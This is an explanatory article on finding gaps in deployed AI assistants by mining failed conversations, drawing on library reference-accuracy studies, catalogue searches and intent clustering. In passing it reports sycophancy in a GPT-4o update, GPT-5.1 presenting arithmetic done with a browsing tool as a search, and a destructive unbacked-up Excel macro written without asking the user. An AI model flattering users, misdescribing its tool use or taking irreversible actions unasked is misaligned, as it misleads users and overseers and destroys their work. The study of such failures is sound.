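# Mining unanswered and failed user queries to find gaps in deployed AI models

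## What an unmet need is and what a log can show of it

Mining failed queries is the practice of searching an AI assistant's stored conversations for requests that went badly, to learn what the model cannot do and where it behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Librarians did something similar with questions they could not answer, and search engine companies with searches that returned nothing or that people gave up on. The companies behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now do it with millions of conversations, mostly by having other language models read them. These records are incomplete because people use an assistant to get something done in their own lives, and the developer sees only their exchange with the assistant.

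### One failed conversation

Suppose a tenant who wants to move out without losing the deposit asks an assistant how much notice they have to give. The assistant replies in four tidy paragraphs that thirty days is standard, but the lease requires two months. The tenant half remembers a longer period and asks again, mentioning that the lease runs for a fixed term. The assistant repeats the figure in different words, and the tenant closes the window.

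The need, the request, the response, the outcome and the trace are easy to confuse in this example. The tenant needed to leave the flat with the deposit intact. The request was one sentence that left out the country and the terms of the lease. The response was fluent but wrong. The outcome happened outside the conversation, where the tenant may have checked the lease and found the right period, or may have sent the letter a month late. The developer has only the trace, which consists of two messages, two answers and some timestamps, with nothing after the second answer. A tenant who was happy with that answer would have left the same trace.

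An unmet need is something a person wanted to know or get done that the system did not provide, whether or not the person asked for it. Definitions differ on whether a need has to involve using a system. Hearst (2009), in *Models of the Information Seeking Process*, quotes one that defines an information need as whatever leads someone to use a retrieval system, and a later one that says a person has an information need whenever they require information, however they look for it and whether or not they succeed. Only the later definition covers a tenant who never opened an assistant because they assumed it would be useless with leases. Anyone looking for gaps in a system has reason to prefer this wider definition, although it is awkward to use because no log will contain a need like the tenant's.

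Observers of real searches found that people learn as they read, and that what they want changes along the way. In the simpler standard model that Hearst describes, a person recognises a need, puts it into a query, looks at the results and reformulates until satisfied. Because needs can change during a search, the tenant's second message might be an attempt to repair a failed request, or it might be a slightly different question that the first answer prompted.

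The terms used here predate AI assistants. An interaction log is a stored record of what users typed, what the system returned and what users did next. In *Search log analysis*, a guide to studying web search logs, Jansen (2006) defines a query as a string of zero or more terms that someone submits. He points out that this definition is mechanical, because it covers what the person typed but not what they were after. With an assistant, each message from the user counts as a query. A session is a run of interactions within a limited time, aimed at one or more needs. Web search researchers have set that limit anywhere from five minutes to two hours, so the same log can yield quite different numbers of sessions. For an assistant, the obvious choice is to count each conversation as a session, but our tenant might ask again in a new conversation the next morning. One need would then be split across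 two sessions, one of which may look like a success.

Jansen acknowledges an early criticism of logs, that they do not capture how users perceived a search, what need lay behind it or whether the results satisfied them. Logs on the search engine's server also miss much of what happens on the user's own machine, such as copying text into another window. As early as 1990, researchers added questionnaires to their logging software to ask users directly, but this gave up one of the advantages of logging, which is that it does not interrupt the user.

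*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) makes the same trade-off for ChatGPT. It introduces a browser extension through which people submit a conversation together with its purpose, a note on how it went and a rating from 1 to 5. In a two-week pilot, 25 college students supplied 194 usable reports. The average rating was 4.19, but in 45 of the conversations (about 23%) the student's note or rating indicated that the conversation had not worked out. One student rated a conversation 4 after 16 follow-up exchanges and wrote that the answers were inaccurate about a tenth of the time, though nothing in the transcript marked it as a failure.

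The 23% figure is a limited basis for generalizing because the students chose which conversations to submit, and in 11 of the 45 failures, what the student disliked is unclear from both the note and the transcript. But even without a representative sample, the 16 exchanges show that a user can know an outcome was flawed when the transcript is complete and the rating is good.

### From a need to a repair

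To learn anything from the tenant's conversation, a developer has to rely on a chain of events, and it can break at any link.

1. A need becomes a request. People do not ask for what they assume the assistant cannot do, and what they do ask may leave out the facts on which the answer depends.
2. The request fails. Whether it did depends on a standard, and the user, the developer and an outside expert may each apply a different one.
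3. The failure leaves a failure signal, an observable event such as a complaint, a rephrasing or an exit that an analyst takes as evidence that a request failed. Often there is no overt signal: Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, put the share of such failures at 79% in a sample of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.
4. Someone finds the signal. At this scale the finder is usually an AI judge, a language model that labels or grades conversations, and it can overlook failures or report ones that did not occur.
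5. Someone diagnoses the cause. The same wrong answer can come from an unclear request, from a task beyond the model's ability, or from misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends although the model could have behaved otherwise.
6. The developer changes something. The change may miss the cause, or fix it and break something else.

The events run from need to repair, but the analyst starts in the middle, with a signal such as a complaint, and has to infer the failure and the need behind it. The analyst therefore has to distinguish recall, the share of all failures that a search for the signal finds, from precision, the share of the conversations it returns that are real failures. In an invented log of 100,000 conversations, 2,000 fail, and users complain in 200 of those. Another 500 users, whose requests went fine, write something that reads like a complaint.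 A search for complaints then returns 700 conversations. Its recall is 200 out of 2,000, or 10%, and its precision is 200 out of 700, or about 29%. An analyst can improve either number while making the other worse, and a log alone gives no direct way to compute recall, because the failures that left no signal haven't been counted.

Some failures, though, are very hard to detect without the user's reaction. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI judges to read ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsens. In one, the user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, which could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking which the user meant and without a backup. The user ran it and reported, with some annoyance, that all the data was gone. A judge that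 saw only the request and the code might well have judged the code acceptable.

One working system covers most of the chain. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States runs an assistant that answers questions about its supercomputers by retrieving passages from the documentation and handing them to a language model. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, built a pipeline that reads the assistant's log and assigns each failure to one of five causes: missing documentation, failed retrieval, bad system instructions, an error by the model, or a broken tool. To the person asking, missing documentation and failed retrieval can look identical, since either way the answer is poor. The pipeline separates them by checking two things without looking at the answer:

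- whether the retrieved passages contained enough to answer the question;
- whether the necessary information existed anywhere in the documentation.

If the retrieved passages lacked the information needed to answer the query but it existed elsewhere, retrieval failed. If the information didn't exist anywhere, somebody has to write it. If the passages were sufficient, the model failed to use them correctly.

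Over 2,174 exchanges, the share of failures that the pipeline could not assign to any cause fell from 41.4% to 14.2%. On 150 exchanges that three experts had also labelled, its agreement with them rose from 108 to 123 after Jiang and colleagues revised its rules and prompts. It still disagreed with the experts in 18% of cases, even though the documentation is a finite collection that one can search to check whether an answer is missing. A general assistant that answers from its training has no such collection to search. The researchers tested repairs in controlled experiments, but at the time of writing none of the proposed documentation changes had reached the live assistant.

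An episode in April 2025 shows what can happen at that last link when a developer does act on user signals. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that steer training. Because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, in combination with other changes. In terms of the chain, the ratings went more or less straight from signal to change, without anyone first asking what each thumbs-up was rewarding.

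### Finding a failure and counting it

Developers test models extensively before release, but they still need users to show them failures because, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) write in *Clio*, such assessments can test only for "issues we think to look for". Clio is Anthropic's system for studying conversations with Claude in aggregate. It groups similar conversations and describes each group, so that an analyst can browse what people do with the model without deciding beforehand what to search for.

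The sycophantic update is a fair example of the limit. Results from OpenAI's prepared tests generally looked good, as did those from a small user trial, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test and trial results. After two days of general use, it was clear that something was wrong.

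A developer can use a failure found in real use as a lead to a problem nobody had thought of, or as a data point in an estimate of how common a problem is. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, pursue both aims with one method. They take production traffic (real conversations between users and a released model), cut each conversation off after a user message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. One behaviour this would have exposed before release is what they call calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used a web browsing tool to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a search. A developer would probably not have thought to write a test for that in advance. A handful of clear cases is enough for a lead of this kind, but estimating how often the behaviour occurs requires a different sample.

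The invented log shows why. An analyst who reads the 700 conversations with apparent complaints will come across 200 failures. One who reads 700 conversations drawn at random will come across about 14. For finding problems the complaints are plainly the better pile, at least for the kinds of failure that people complain about. But they say very little about frequency. The failure rate among them is 29%, and dividing the 200 failures by the whole log gives 0.2%, while the true rate is 2%. The random sample, poor as it is in failures, gives 14 out of 700, which is 2%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. (This assumes that whoever reads the 700 recognises every failure, including those without a signal.)

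Developers report the two kinds of sample separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, has one section for challenging prompts and another for representative ones. OpenAI built the challenging set around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that error rates on it do not represent average production traffic.

A set like that can mislead even about the direction of change. Williams and colleagues looked at categories of forbidden content whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. Predictions based on prompts that had caused earlier models to fail were right about whether the frequency would rise or fall in 7 of 13 cases, about what guessing would achieve. Predictions based on replies to a uniform sample of real conversations were right in 12 of 13. Thirteen cases are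 not many, but the result makes sense, since a collection of old models' mistakes is weighted towards the kinds of prompts those models handled badly.

A uniform sample can also miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has a roughly 90% chance of containing no cases. To find severe failures that are this rare, developers still have to use prompts designed to provoke them.

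The uniform sample also excludes some users and conversations. For their main experiments, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it, and left out temporary chats, OpenAI's own staff, enterprise customers and traffic from software built on OpenAI's models. For technical reasons, they also left out every conversation with a file attached, so the tenant's conversation would have been excluded if the tenant had uploaded the lease.

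## How libraries measured the questions they failed to answer

Unlike someone reading a log, a reference librarian can ask people what their questions are for, but libraries still found it hard to measure how often they failed people. Researchers sent in testers with prepared questions, asked users to judge the service, and traced missing books one by one. The failure rates they found depended heavily on the method.

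### What people ask at the desk

The standard account of how people arrive at a question comes from Taylor, in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). He describes four levels of need, which shade into one another:

- The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably could not put into words.
- The conscious need is a description in the person's head, still ambiguous and rambling, which they might try out on a colleague.
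- The formalized need is a reasoned statement of the question in concrete terms.
- The compromised need is the question as the person presents it, after recasting it to suit what they think the library's files can deliver.

The tenant in the previous section would have started with some unease about the deposit. By the time they typed anything, that unease had become a one-sentence question about notice periods, which looks like something an assistant can answer.

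Taylor interviewed librarians who served engineers and scientists, and their examples show that a person's first question can be far from what they need. One person asked for an address from a directory, and the request developed into a search on molds. Another asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* but needed material for a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. People who don't know the librarian tend to start with specific requests like these. Taylor thought they did so partly out of embarrassment, as if a narrow question would hide how little they knew.

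In a reference interview, the librarian talks with the person to work out what they want. The librarian starts from the compromised question and tries to work back through the levels to the formalized need, or even the conscious one, before searching. One librarian Taylor interviewed recalled a man who asked about "contact terminals". The librarian suggested spring terminals and then soldered ones, but the man meant the wrapped type.

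Besides the subject, the librarian tries to learn why the person wants the information, what they already know, how the question fits the way the library organises its files, and what kind of answer they would accept. Taylor thought the reason was probably the most important of these, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they need it. One librarian he interviewed thought a written question did not help at all, because it allows no back-and-forth.

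If the librarian had only looked up the address and the person had left, a tally of questions would have shown a success, even though the need that led to the search on molds would have gone unmet.

Taylor gives no figure for how often this happens, and his evidence is thin. Pikas (2007) points out in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians* that the four levels did not come from the interviews. Taylor had set them out in an earlier paper, where he partly credited another author, and he does not explain how he chose the librarians or analysed what they told him. He also picked specialist libraries because their users bring substantial questions. At an ordinary desk, many users probably want just what they ask for. In *Where Do We Go From Here?*, Bishop and Bartlett (2012) sampled 1,852 exchanges, every 70th from more than three years of records at the University of Kentucky's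 libraries, and found that two-thirds were about where something was in the library.

### Testing librarians with known answers

In unobtrusive testing, researchers write questions whose answers they know, and trained proxies ask them of librarians who don't know they are being tested. The method does not rely on the librarian's or the user's opinion of the exchange. It also does not involve real patrons, whose questions librarians treat as confidential.

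Peter Hernon and Charles McClure published the best-known of these tests in 1986. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) describes how graduate students posing as library users visited 26 public and academic libraries and asked 15 questions at each, 390 in total. All the libraries belonged to a federal programme that supplies them with US government publications, and all the answers were in those publications, so the librarians had the sources they needed.

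The librarians answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62%. Specialists in government documents answered 65% correctly, and general reference librarians 59%. Other tests of this kind had found rates of 50% or higher. Hernon and McClure derived what they called the "55 percent rule" from all these results. The rule is that librarians correctly answer about 55% of the factual and bibliographic questions they receive.

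In 64% of the 149 failures, the librarian gave wrong information. In 20% the librarian said "don't know" and ended the exchange, and in 15% the librarian claimed that the library had no source for the answer, although the study was designed so that it did. A real user would have had little reason to complain about most of these failures, because a plausible wrong figure looks like an answer.

The result caused an uproar among librarians, and the arguments went on for two decades. John Richardson titled his larger 2002 study of reference accuracy *Reference Is Better Than We Thought*. Tewell lists several weaknesses in the original test. For example, the students approached whoever they took to be the reference librarian, so they may sometimes have questioned support staff.

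*Whatever Happened to "Always Cite the Source?"* (Agosto and Anderton, 2007) summarises a more basic objection from Andrew Hubbertz, that the score depends on how hard the questions are. Researchers commonly dropped questions that nearly every library got right or nearly every library got wrong. Dropping them makes sense because they do little to separate good libraries from bad ones, but it leaves questions of middling difficulty, which will produce a middling score.

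Suppose that 60% of the questions at a library desk are easy and the librarians get 95% of them right, 25% are moderately difficult and they get 60% right, and 15% are hard and they get 20% right. Overall, they answer 75% correctly (57 + 15 + 3). A researcher who tests them only on moderately difficult questions will report 60%, and will report the same figure for a library where almost all the questions are easy.

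The results of real tests vary about as much as this would suggest. Agosto and Anderton telephoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada and asked each one five questions that library science students had once asked by phone, such as the date of Valentine's Day and the population of Montana. Of the 125 answers, 117 (93.6%) were right. An earlier test of 21 Canadian libraries used topics from current newspapers, including whether it was legal to sell a particular petrol additive, and 34.2% of the answers were right. Neither figure is a better estimate of how well librarians do in general. Agosto and Anderton used real questions, but they chose them from a list of only eight and limited themselves to ones that were quick to look up.

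The score also depends on what counts as a correct answer. In Maryland in 1983, researchers put the same 40 questions to 60 library outlets and counted 55% of the answers as correct. Dudak re-examined the published results in *The Myth of Half Right Reference* and found that the researchers gave no credit to a librarian who handed over a source containing the answer or sent the user to the right place in the library. Counting these responses and referrals to other institutions as correct raises the figure to 80.7%. Including every referral seems generous, because the published categories do not show whether the user then got an answer.

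The share of answers that were plainly false varied even more than the overall accuracy rates. In Maryland it was 5.7%. In a test of health and hospital libraries that Agosto and Anderton cite, it was 3.6%, and another quarter of the questions ended in a referral. In Hernon and McClure's test it was about a quarter of all questions. A false answer is usually worse for the person asking than a referral, but a single accuracy rate doesn't distinguish between them.

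Whitlatch (1989), in *Unobtrusive Studies and the Quality of Academic Library Reference Services*, asked how well a test represents the main body of reference questions. Fifteen questions about government publications clearly do not represent the questions at a desk where most people ask where something is. OpenAI makes the same point when it warns that error rates on its challenging prompts do not represent production traffic.

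The 55% figure is therefore not reliable as a general rate. The tests did show that trained staff sometimes give wrong answers even when the right source is in the building, and that everyone at the desk may miss the error. The tests can also be used to compare libraries, as long as every library gets the same questions. According to Tewell, Hubbertz thought they were best suited to this use.

### Whether the user would come back

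In 1989, Joan Durrance proposed measuring whether a person would be willing to return to the same staff member with another question. Unlike an accuracy test, this measure works for questions that have no single right answer. It also captures a practical consequence, because people who don't come back take their later questions elsewhere, and librarians never learn what they were.

In *Maybe the 55 Percent Rule Doesn't Tell the Whole Story* (1995), Jardine used a survey at the University at Albany to judge success solely by how satisfied users were with the librarians' behaviour, including their attitude and interest. A friendly librarian who gives a wrong answer can do well on such a survey. Users often can't check the answer, either. In Agosto and Anderton's calls, the librarian named no source in 86 of 125 cases.

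Taylor's interviews contain some evidence that even expert users are poor judges of what they receive. One librarian found it frustrating when a person was satisfied with a search that the librarian knew had not gone far enough. Another, who gave chemists and engineers several papers reporting different values for the same property, estimated that only 1% of them weighed the papers against each other. Most reportedly took the first number in the pile, and others averaged the numbers or picked the one that best fitted their own. These are one person's impressions, but they concern professionals working in their own field.

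In *Evaluating Reference Service in a Large Academic Library*, Elzy, Nourie and colleagues had students ask each of 19 librarians at Illinois State University ten questions with known answers. The students scored every exchange for accuracy and, separately, for how responsive and helpful the librarian had been. A researcher needs both scores to find the pleasant conversations that ended in a wrong answer.

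### Where a search for a book breaks down

Finding a particular book is a simpler task than answering a question, and it allows a more exact diagnosis. Paul Kantor, who worked on the mathematics of library performance, divided the search into four stages. The library must have bought the book, nobody else may be using it, it must be in its proper place, and the user must manage to find it. The probability of success is the product of the four:

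P(success) = P(bought) × P(free, given bought) × P(in place, given free) × P(found, given in place)

Each probability after the first is conditional, meaning that it applies only to requests that got through the earlier stages. With illustrative values of 0.90, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.90, the product is 0.62. No stage fails more than 15% of the time, yet nearly four requests in ten come to nothing. For 1,000 requests, the failures fall as follows:

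| Stage | Requests that reach it | Pass rate | Requests that fail there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library bought the book | 1,000 | 0.90 | 100 |
| Nobody else is using it | 900 | 0.85 | 135 |
| It is in its proper place | 765 | 0.90 | 76 |
| The user finds it | 689 | 0.90 | 69 |

The method counts each failure only at the first stage that went wrong. If a book is out on loan and the user has also copied down the wrong shelf number, the method counts the failure under the loan and doesn't record the copying mistake. Fewer requests therefore reach the user stage than the buying stage, so the user stage accounts for only 69 failures and the buying stage for 100, though both have a pass rate of 0.90.

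It also means that fixing a stage would rescue fewer requests than failed there. If the library bought all 100 missing titles, only about 69 of the 100 requests would succeed at the rates in the table, because some of the books would be on loan, misplaced or overlooked. If no book were ever on loan when someone wanted it, about 109 of the 135 requests that failed for that reason would succeed.

*Causes and Dynamics of User Frustration in an Academic Library* (Saracevic, Shaw and Kantor, 1977) applied the method to a science and technology library at Case Western Reserve University. Researchers stood at the catalogue, asked people which books they were looking for, and questioned them again as they left. They then looked for every book a user had failed to get. They did this for six days in April 1972, when borrowers could keep a book for the whole semester, and for nine days in November 1974,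 after the library had cut the loan period to four weeks.

| | 1972, semester loans | 1974, four-week loans |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 423 | 437 |
| Failed: not bought | 52 | 38 |
| Failed: on loan or in use | 85 | 52 |
| Failed: missing or out of place | 31 | 48 |
| Failed: user error | 52 | 54 |
| Succeeded | 203 (48%) | 245 (56%) |

The share of library-owned books that nobody else was using rose from 77% to 87%, while the other three pass rates moved by three percentage points or less. Replacing only that rate in the 1972 product predicts a success rate of about 54%, and the observed 56% is within sampling error of that. The comparison has no control group and compares an April with a November, so the loan rule may not account for all of the improvement, but a simulation before the change had predicted an improvement of this kind.

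The prediction depends on the causes acting independently. Saracevic and colleagues assume that a book returned from loan is as likely to end up in its proper place as the books already in the building. They also note that the books in high demand are the ones most often missing, which gives some reason to doubt this assumption. The four rates would multiply to the observed success rate in any data, because each rate is one count divided by the count before it and the intermediate counts cancel. The match is therefore not evidence that the causes are independent.

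In each survey, more than 20 of the books people wanted were missing without the staff knowing, so the catalogue still listed them as available. A study based only on the library's records would presumably have attributed those failures to the users.

Some failures recorded as user error look more like the library's fault. People misread codes such as a "q" above the shelf number, which meant that the book was shelved with oversize volumes, and "Geology", which meant that it was in the Geology Department's collection, whatever its subject. Saracevic and colleagues accept that the library is partly responsible for such mistakes. Rinkel and McCandless, who tried the method at the University of Illinois, concluded that the order of stages is useful but that each library has to define its own categories.

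Raw counts of causes can also mislead, because fewer requests reach the later stages. In a survey at the health sciences library of the University of Ilorin in Nigeria, Alao, Folorunso and Saka traced 876 failures among 2,221 requests. The library did not own the book in 288 cases, and the user was at fault in 146, which makes buying look like twice as big a problem as user error. But the failure rate among requests that reached each stage was 13% for buying and 10% for users.

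The Cleveland library owned about 90% of the books its users asked for, a similar share to other university libraries, including Yale's, which was some fifteen times larger. Saracevic and colleagues took this as a sign that libraries had become very good at choosing what to buy. They also mentioned, but did not pursue, the possibility that users of a small library learn to look for fewer titles. This seems likely if Taylor was right that people fit their questions to what they expect the system to deliver. The 90% figure would then be high partly because users had stopped asking for books they didn't expect to find.

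### Denied access to electronic journals

Publishers' computers now record some of these failures automatically for electronic journals. COUNTER, the standard publishers follow when they report usage to libraries, includes counts of "turnaways", in which a reader tries to open an item and is denied access. It has separate counts for items the library has no licence for and items that too many of the library's readers were already using. These correspond closely to Kantor's first two stages, in which the library never bought the book or someone else has it.

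Libraries can compare turnaways with older evidence of unmet demand, such as requests to borrow from other libraries. *SPEC Kit 352*, a survey by the Association of Research Libraries, found that libraries generally review these requests once a year, along with loans and the use of electronic resources. A request to borrow takes more effort than a click on a link, so it is better evidence of a real need, but it is also much rarer. Saracevic and colleagues put interlibrary loans at under 5% of the demand on academic libraries.

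Turnaways have no equivalent of Kantor's last two stages. A broken link is the electronic version of a misplaced book, but a reader who follows one may never reach the page where the publisher would record a refusal. A reader whose catalogue search returns nothing may never reach it either. The publisher also has to identify the reader's library, usually from the network address or a login. When a student at home forgets to log in, the site refuses access, but the refusal does not appear in the university's figures.

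A turnaway can also overstate the need. It counts the same whether the reader gave up on a piece of research, clicked from mild curiosity, or found a free copy of the article a minute later. Readers who know that the library does not subscribe to a journal may not click at all, so a journal it has lacked for years can show few turnaways even if many people would read it.

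## Requests for which the system has nothing to return

A library catalogue search that finds nothing is one of the clearest signs of failure, because the software records the number of matches and nobody has to guess the result from the user's behaviour. It is much harder to tell why the search found nothing and whether the library lacked anything the person needed.

### Empty results in library catalogues

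Thomas Peters studied library catalog searches at the University of Missouri–Kansas City in "When Smart People Fail" (1989) and found that about 40% failed. Blecic, Bangalore and colleagues report in *Using Transaction Log Analysis to Improve OPAC Retrieval Results* that Peters attributed 39.1% of the failures to items the library did not hold and 20.8% to misspellings and typing errors. Gaps in the collection therefore caused about 16% of all searches to fail.

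Later studies found both higher and lower rates. Rhonda Hunter reported in 1991 that 54.2% of searches at North Carolina State University returned nothing. At Vanderbilt University, 32% of more than a million searches returned nothing. Getz (1992), the library's director, warned that it would be naive to conclude that the catalogue satisfied people the other 68% of the time.

These rates depend partly on how strictly the software matches words. Moulaison examined three days of searches at The College of New Jersey in March 2007 and found that 1,071 of 3,698 (29%) returned nothing. The default search looked for titles that began with exactly what the user typed, and it returned nothing in 606 of 1,163 cases (52%). Typing "The" at the start of a title made it fail. A keyword search that accepted records containing any of the user's words returned nothing in 17 of 452 cases (4%). Both options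 searched the same collection, though people may have used them for different kinds of search. The keyword search also returned records that lacked some of the user's words, so its low rate doesn't show that it served people better.

Blecic and colleagues tried to sort empty results by cause at the University of Illinois at Chicago. In four days of searches in autumn 1995, they found 2,435 correctly formed searches that returned nothing:

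| Apparent reason | Searches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Title, subject or author wrong, or not in the catalogue | 1,611 | 66% |
| Misspelling | 259 | 11% |
| Unsuccessful keyword search | 212 | 9% |
| Exact repeat of an earlier search | 182 | 7% |
| Title typed with its initial "a", "an" or "the" | 100 | 4% |
| Author's first name typed first | 71 | 3% |

The first row combines three of their categories. A librarian choosing books would want to split this row more than any other, because the log records a misremembered title the same way as a title the library never bought.

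After the librarians rewrote the catalogue's introductory screens, with clearer examples and advice on names and initial articles, the share of searches returning nothing fell from 35% to 31%, although nobody had set out to fill gaps in the collection. The new screens may not account for the whole drop, because the comparison is between an autumn and a spring term.

Some searches return nothing because the user and the catalogue use different words for the same topic. Graham (2004), in *Subject No-hits Searches in an Academic Library Online Catalog*, reviewed the failed subject searches at the University of Lethbridge every week and tried to find relevant material by other routes. One user had searched for "assisted human reproduction", but the catalogue filed the topic under "human reproductive technology". Graham added a cross-reference so that future searches for the user's phrase would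 lead to the material. Graham also notes that an empty result can be a success if the user expected it, as when a student checks that nobody has already written about a thesis topic.

Even a request to borrow an item from another library does not prove that the user's own library lacks it. Seaman's *Online Catalog Failure as Reflected through Interlibrary Loan Error Requests* found that Ohio State University's library sent back about 9% of its users' borrowing requests in 1988–89, 1,369 in all, because staff had found the items in the library's own catalogue. These users had a real need and had wrongly concluded that their library could not meet it.

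One need can also produce several empty results, because users often search again after a failure. In New Jersey, users changed the terms and tried again after 52% of failed searches, switched to another index, such as from titles to keywords, after 36%, and repeated the same search immediately after 10%. (Some did more than one of these.) They stopped after only 9%. A count of empty results therefore gives more weight to the needs of users who keep trying than to those of users who give up at once.

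### Results without an answer

Web search engines rarely return an empty page, because almost any query matches something among billions of documents. The user gets a full list of results whether or not any of them are useful. To find gaps in the collection, the operator has to detect when a normal-looking list contains no answer.

In *Juru at TREC 2004*, Yom-Tov, Fine and colleagues (2004) at IBM's laboratory in Haifa predicted how difficult a query would be and used the prediction to adjust the search engine's settings. In 2005 they extended the work to missing-content queries, for which the collection has no relevant document.

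The 2005 method compares the top results for the whole query with the top results for its parts. For the query "houseboat deposit dispute", the program also searches for smaller pieces, such as "houseboat" and "deposit dispute", and counts how many of the top documents in each list also appear in the list for the whole query. If the collection contains good pages on this topic, they should rank fairly high in several of the lists. If it contains none, the whole query will probably bring up some pages about houseboats and others about rented flats, and the lists will overlap less. A learning algorithm, trained on queries whose results people have judged, uses the counts to estimate the quality of the results.

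This needs nothing from the user, so it can flag a query even when the person leaves without a word. But low agreement is only indirect evidence of missing content. An ambiguous query can scatter the results in the same way when a perfectly good page exists, and a collection full of pages that repeat the same mistake could produce high agreement. (The tenant's thirty-day notice period might well be on hundreds of pages.)

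Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft and the researcher danah boyd described a more dangerous kind of gap, which they called a data void. This is a search term for which little relevant material exists, or for which most of what exists is bad. Before the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, hardly anyone had reason to search for the town or write about it. When many people suddenly searched for it, little established material existed to compete with whatever anyone chose to publish. People who want to spread a false story can look for such terms and publish material that matches them before reliable sources do. The search engine then returns results, and users may click on them and leave satisfied, so checking for empty result pages or unhappy users may not reveal the gap.

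Google's Question Hub showed publishers questions from users that it could not find good answers to online, so that the publishers could write them. Google has since closed the service. A list of unanswered questions does not show why nobody has answered them. Some will have no known answer, and others may interest too few people to justify writing a page.

### Grouping the requests an assistant does not recognise

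The customer service assistants that banks and telephone companies introduced in the 2010s are closer to a library catalogue than to a web search engine. Each has a fixed list of tasks it can help with, called intents, such as reporting a lost card. A classifier compares the user's first message with the list and gives each intent a confidence score. If no score reaches a set threshold, the assistant gives a reply such as "I didn't understand", and the message goes into a pool of unrecognised requests.

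Rabinovich, Vetzler and colleagues report in *Gaining Insights into Unrecognized User Utterances in Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2022) that a large assistant can receive more than 100,000 requests a day and that between 20% and 60% of conversations fail at this first step. They built a pipeline at IBM to turn the unrecognized requests into something a person can read, and the company deployed it in a commercial system.

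1. **Collecting.** The pipeline takes the requests that fell below the threshold and cleans up the text. A language model then converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that requests with similar meanings lie close together.
2. **Clustering.** The program goes through the vectors in random order. If a request is similar enough to the centre of an existing cluster, it joins the closest one, and the program recalculates that cluster's centre as the average of its members. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster. The program repeats the whole pass until the clusters settle, then sets aside any cluster below a minimum size. An optional further step applies the same procedure to the cluster centres, which merges similar clusters.
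3. **Choosing representatives.** A cluster may contain hundreds of requests, so the program picks a few that are both common and different from one another.
4. **Naming.** The program treats each cluster as one document and looks for a phrase of up to three words that is frequent in that cluster and rare in the others. In requests to an assistant that answered questions about Covid-19, one cluster of 28 got the name "difference covid flu".

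The clustering method suits this kind of data because nobody knows in advance how many topics the pool contains, and many requests are unlike any other. In one sample from a live system, about half of the requests fell outside every cluster.

The third step uses a determinantal point process, a way of drawing random subsets that favours variety. Each request's vector gets a length that reflects how often people made that request. For two requests with lengths *a* and *b* and similarity *c*, the chance of choosing the pair is proportional to

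a² × b² × (1 − c²)

The first two factors favour common requests, and the last shrinks towards zero as the two requests become more alike. In the Covid-19 data, four people asked whether covid is the same as the flu, three asked how it differs from the flu, and one asked whether it is the same as a cold. Suppose the lengths equal these counts, the two flu questions have a similarity of 0.98, and the first flu question and the cold question have a similarity of 0.5. The two flu questions then score 16 × 9 × 0.04, or about 6, and the first flu question and the cold question score 16 × 1 × 0.75, or 12. The program is about twice as likely to choose the second pair, although fewer people asked about colds.

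Rabinovich and colleagues tested their clustering method on six collections of requests that people had already sorted by intent. Three of the collections came from real assistants in telecoms, finance and retail. The researchers scored agreement with the human sorting on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Their method generally beat HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm. On the finance data, for example, it scored 0.56 to HDBSCAN's 0.49 and placed 74% of the requests in clusters, compared with 36%. On the telecom data, HDBSCAN scored zero because it put nearly every request into one cluster.

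The scores leave out the requests that the method did not cluster, though, and there could be many. Its highest score on any collection, 0.89, covered only 16% of the requests. The test data was also tidier than a real pool, since every request in it belonged to an intent that somebody had defined.

Three annotators compared ways of choosing representative requests for 50 clusters from a live system. A majority agreed on a preference in 47 cases, and in 37 of those they preferred the pipeline's choice to requests picked at random or by frequency. The pipeline's names for intents were less impressive, with moderate average similarity in meaning to the names people had given the same intents, and a more elaborate naming method did no better overall. None of these tests measured whether analysts who used the pipeline found more gaps or fixed them sooner.

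A cluster may point to something the assistant lacks, but it may also contain new ways of asking for an existing service, which call for more training examples, or a brief surge of interest that isn't worth building anything for. Someone has to read the representative requests and decide which it is. Requests outside the clusters pose a different problem, because the algorithm can't distinguish a need that only one person expressed from gibberish.

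Newer systems use language models for more of this work. Zendesk, which provides customer support software, groups its clients' support tickets partly to find gaps in their help pages. *RAILS* (Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski, 2026) describes how a language model reads each ticket and either assigns it to an existing topic, creates a new topic, or sets it aside as having no content. In a test on about 440,000 tickets from four companies, the system placed 93–96% of each company's tickets in a topic. It also keeps its topics from one week to the next, so an analyst can see whether a gap persists after someone has written a help page. Anthropic's Clio groups conversations with a general assistant in a broadly similar way.

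### Requests that the system mistakes for familiar ones

The pool contains only requests that the classifier matched with low confidence. If someone asks a banking assistant for a service it doesn't offer, and the classifier matches the request with high confidence to a service it does offer, the assistant does the wrong thing and the request never reaches the pool.

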